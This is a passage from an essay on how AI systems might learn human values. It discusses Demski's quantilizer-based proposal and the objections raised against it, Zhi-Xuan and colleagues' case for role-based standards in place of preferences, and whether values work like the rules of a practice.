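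To show that such a system might be possible, Demski built on the idea of a *quantilizer*, which draws options from a source that is unlikely to produce disasters, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10 per cent. Most optimisers instead choose the option with the highest score. This is dangerous if the scoring is slightly wrong, because the error may be the reason that option scored highest. A quantilizer needs a way of scoring options, a safe source and a percentage.

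Demski wanted the machine to learn all three. In his construction, each option is a bundle containing an answer, a scoring method, a safe source and a percentage. The machine takes three bundles and uses the scoring method from the first, the source from the second and the percentage from the third to choose a new bundle. It can combine three of these new bundles in the same way to reach the next level, and so on. He looks for a collection of bundles that this process leaves unchanged. That collection depends on the bundles the process started with. When people give feedback about anything at any level, the machine revises its beliefs about which starting collections are good.

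Demski admitted that the construction fails in two ways. First, someone has to decide permanently how each piece of feedback should change the machine's beliefs about the starting collections. The machine therefore can't reinterpret feedback as it learns more about people, although this ability was one of the main things he wanted. Second, a harmful bundle at the start could choose harmless-looking successors with subtle flaws and then disappear, so feedback on the final collection would not reach it. People could remove harmful starting bundles one by one, but the machine would not learn from this to recognise similar ones.

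Jérémy, one of three researchers who reviewed the proposal in 2021, objected to language as an example because it has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and good writing in one genre may be bad in another. A machine could become better than people at many kinds of writing without getting closer to one ideal. This seems right, but it weakens Demski's example more than his requirements, because newspapers also have standards that an editor can be wrong about.

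Jérémy's other objection is more serious. A system that judges its own way of learning depends heavily on where it starts, so two such systems may examine themselves carefully and still disagree about which feedback to trust. A machine therefore needs some good starting assumptions, even if it can revise all of them. The stranger had a similar problem when she brought her rules for chess into agreement with her judgements about moves, since more than one combination of rules and judgements could agree.

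Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people could give useful feedback at very high levels, because they often miss things in the abstract that they would notice in a concrete case. He also questioned whether a machine has to learn at every level. A machine with a reasonable idea of what it is to be helpful might do well enough without interpreting everything perfectly, and simply treating feedback as uncertain often helps. Demski replied to a similar point that he wanted a method nobody could expect to improve on, and was not trying to get normativity exactly right. If people could say what was wrong with the method, they could tell the machine, and it would take this into account. Shah found that aim more attractive, but his first objection still applies to it, since people can only tell the machine about faults they have noticed.

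### Learning a role instead of a person's values

A good waiter brings a diner the cake she orders, tells her if it contains nuts and doesn't press her to have a third slice. He can do this without knowing whether she eats cake because she loves it or because she is weak-willed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should likewise follow standards suited to their social roles, instead of trying to satisfy preferences.

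They point out that many systems already learn something like this. Developers often train language models by asking people to compare two answers, usually on which is more helpful, truthful or harmless. They describe the result as matching human preferences, but a person can judge that an answer is helpful without wanting it herself, just as a food critic can recognise a well-made dish that he dislikes. Such judgements are evidence about a standard for assistants.

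Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would be uncertain about what its user values, and would not assume that she wants the same things in different contexts. If she has to choose between two careers that she can't compare, it would help her understand both without pretending to know which is better. It might put her deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and it would refuse to help her harm someone.

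This makes the problem more like learning a practice, because other people can say whether an assistant has behaved well, as players can object to a move. But the original problem remains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences to help her. To put her deeper values before her request, it would also have to know which was which. The waiter has the same problem if the diner orders cake after telling him last week never to let her order it again.

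Somebody also has to decide what the role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards. Where they can't agree in practice, an AI system could follow standards they would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation, or different groups could use different systems if this harmed nobody else. People may well find it easier to agree that assistants should not help with fraud than to rank everything they care about. But what they would agree to depends on the conditions of the negotiation, such as how much they know and whether some can threaten the others, and choosing fair conditions requires a further normative judgement.

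Drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks on training, some philosophers propose teaching machines standards of correct performance through examples. A machine would see people from different cultures and social groups carry out the same instruction in many situations. Alternatively, people would tell it only whether they were satisfied, since any explanation they gave would itself need interpreting. This could teach a machine what "clear the table" means in a restaurant and in a carpenter's workshop. But it would not settle what to do in a new kind of situation, where even people with the same training may disagree.

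### How far values are like practices

In the chess club, a player who takes back an illegal move returns to a rule she shares with her opponent, but there may be no such rule when people disown other things they have done. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah gives the example of someone who would rather have two chocolates in 31 days than one in 30. Thirty days later, he takes one chocolate immediately instead of waiting a day for two.

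Most people would say that he slipped on the thirtieth day, and if he regretted it afterwards, that would be some evidence for this. But he might equally decide that his earlier plan was too strict and that he had been right to enjoy himself. Both choices were his own, and the rest of his behaviour may not show an observer which one he would consider the mistake if he thought about it properly.

In other cases, nobody shows any regret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the idea, which they credit to Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Suppose a woman grew up where girls are not allowed to study, and says that she has never wanted to. She chooses consistently and without regret. If she moved to a city where women went to university, she might come to want it badly, but city life might also make her want things that do her no good. Observing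 her in both places would show that her preferences had changed, but not which preferences were better for her.

Whole societies may also value the wrong things. The villagers who forgot to carry could discover their mistake by counting their fruit, but it is much less clear what comparable check could show a society that it was wrong about slavery. It is more plausible that a society's approval is evidence about what is valuable, and sometimes very bad evidence, than that it makes things valuable. If a society's values were correct simply because its members shared them, as the rules of chess are correct because players accept them, then anyone who condemned slavery in a society that approved of it would have been mistaken, and few people would accept that.

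An observer of such a society might learn more by asking whose reactions she had recorded. Slaves presumably objected to slavery even when everyone who wrote its laws approved of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about people who label harmful material for AI developers. If most labellers don't notice that an image is demeaning, a model trained on their labels will learn to ignore it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to the people whom the image is likely to harm, who may also understand the harm better. Losing a chess game to a bishop, by contrast, gives a player no special authority about how bishops move.

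A machine that learns values by taking part can also change them. The stranger can try an illegal move and learn from the other players' objections that it is illegal, without changing the rules of chess. But if a film service recommends thrillers for a year and the user comes to love them, the service can't conclude that she had wanted them all along.
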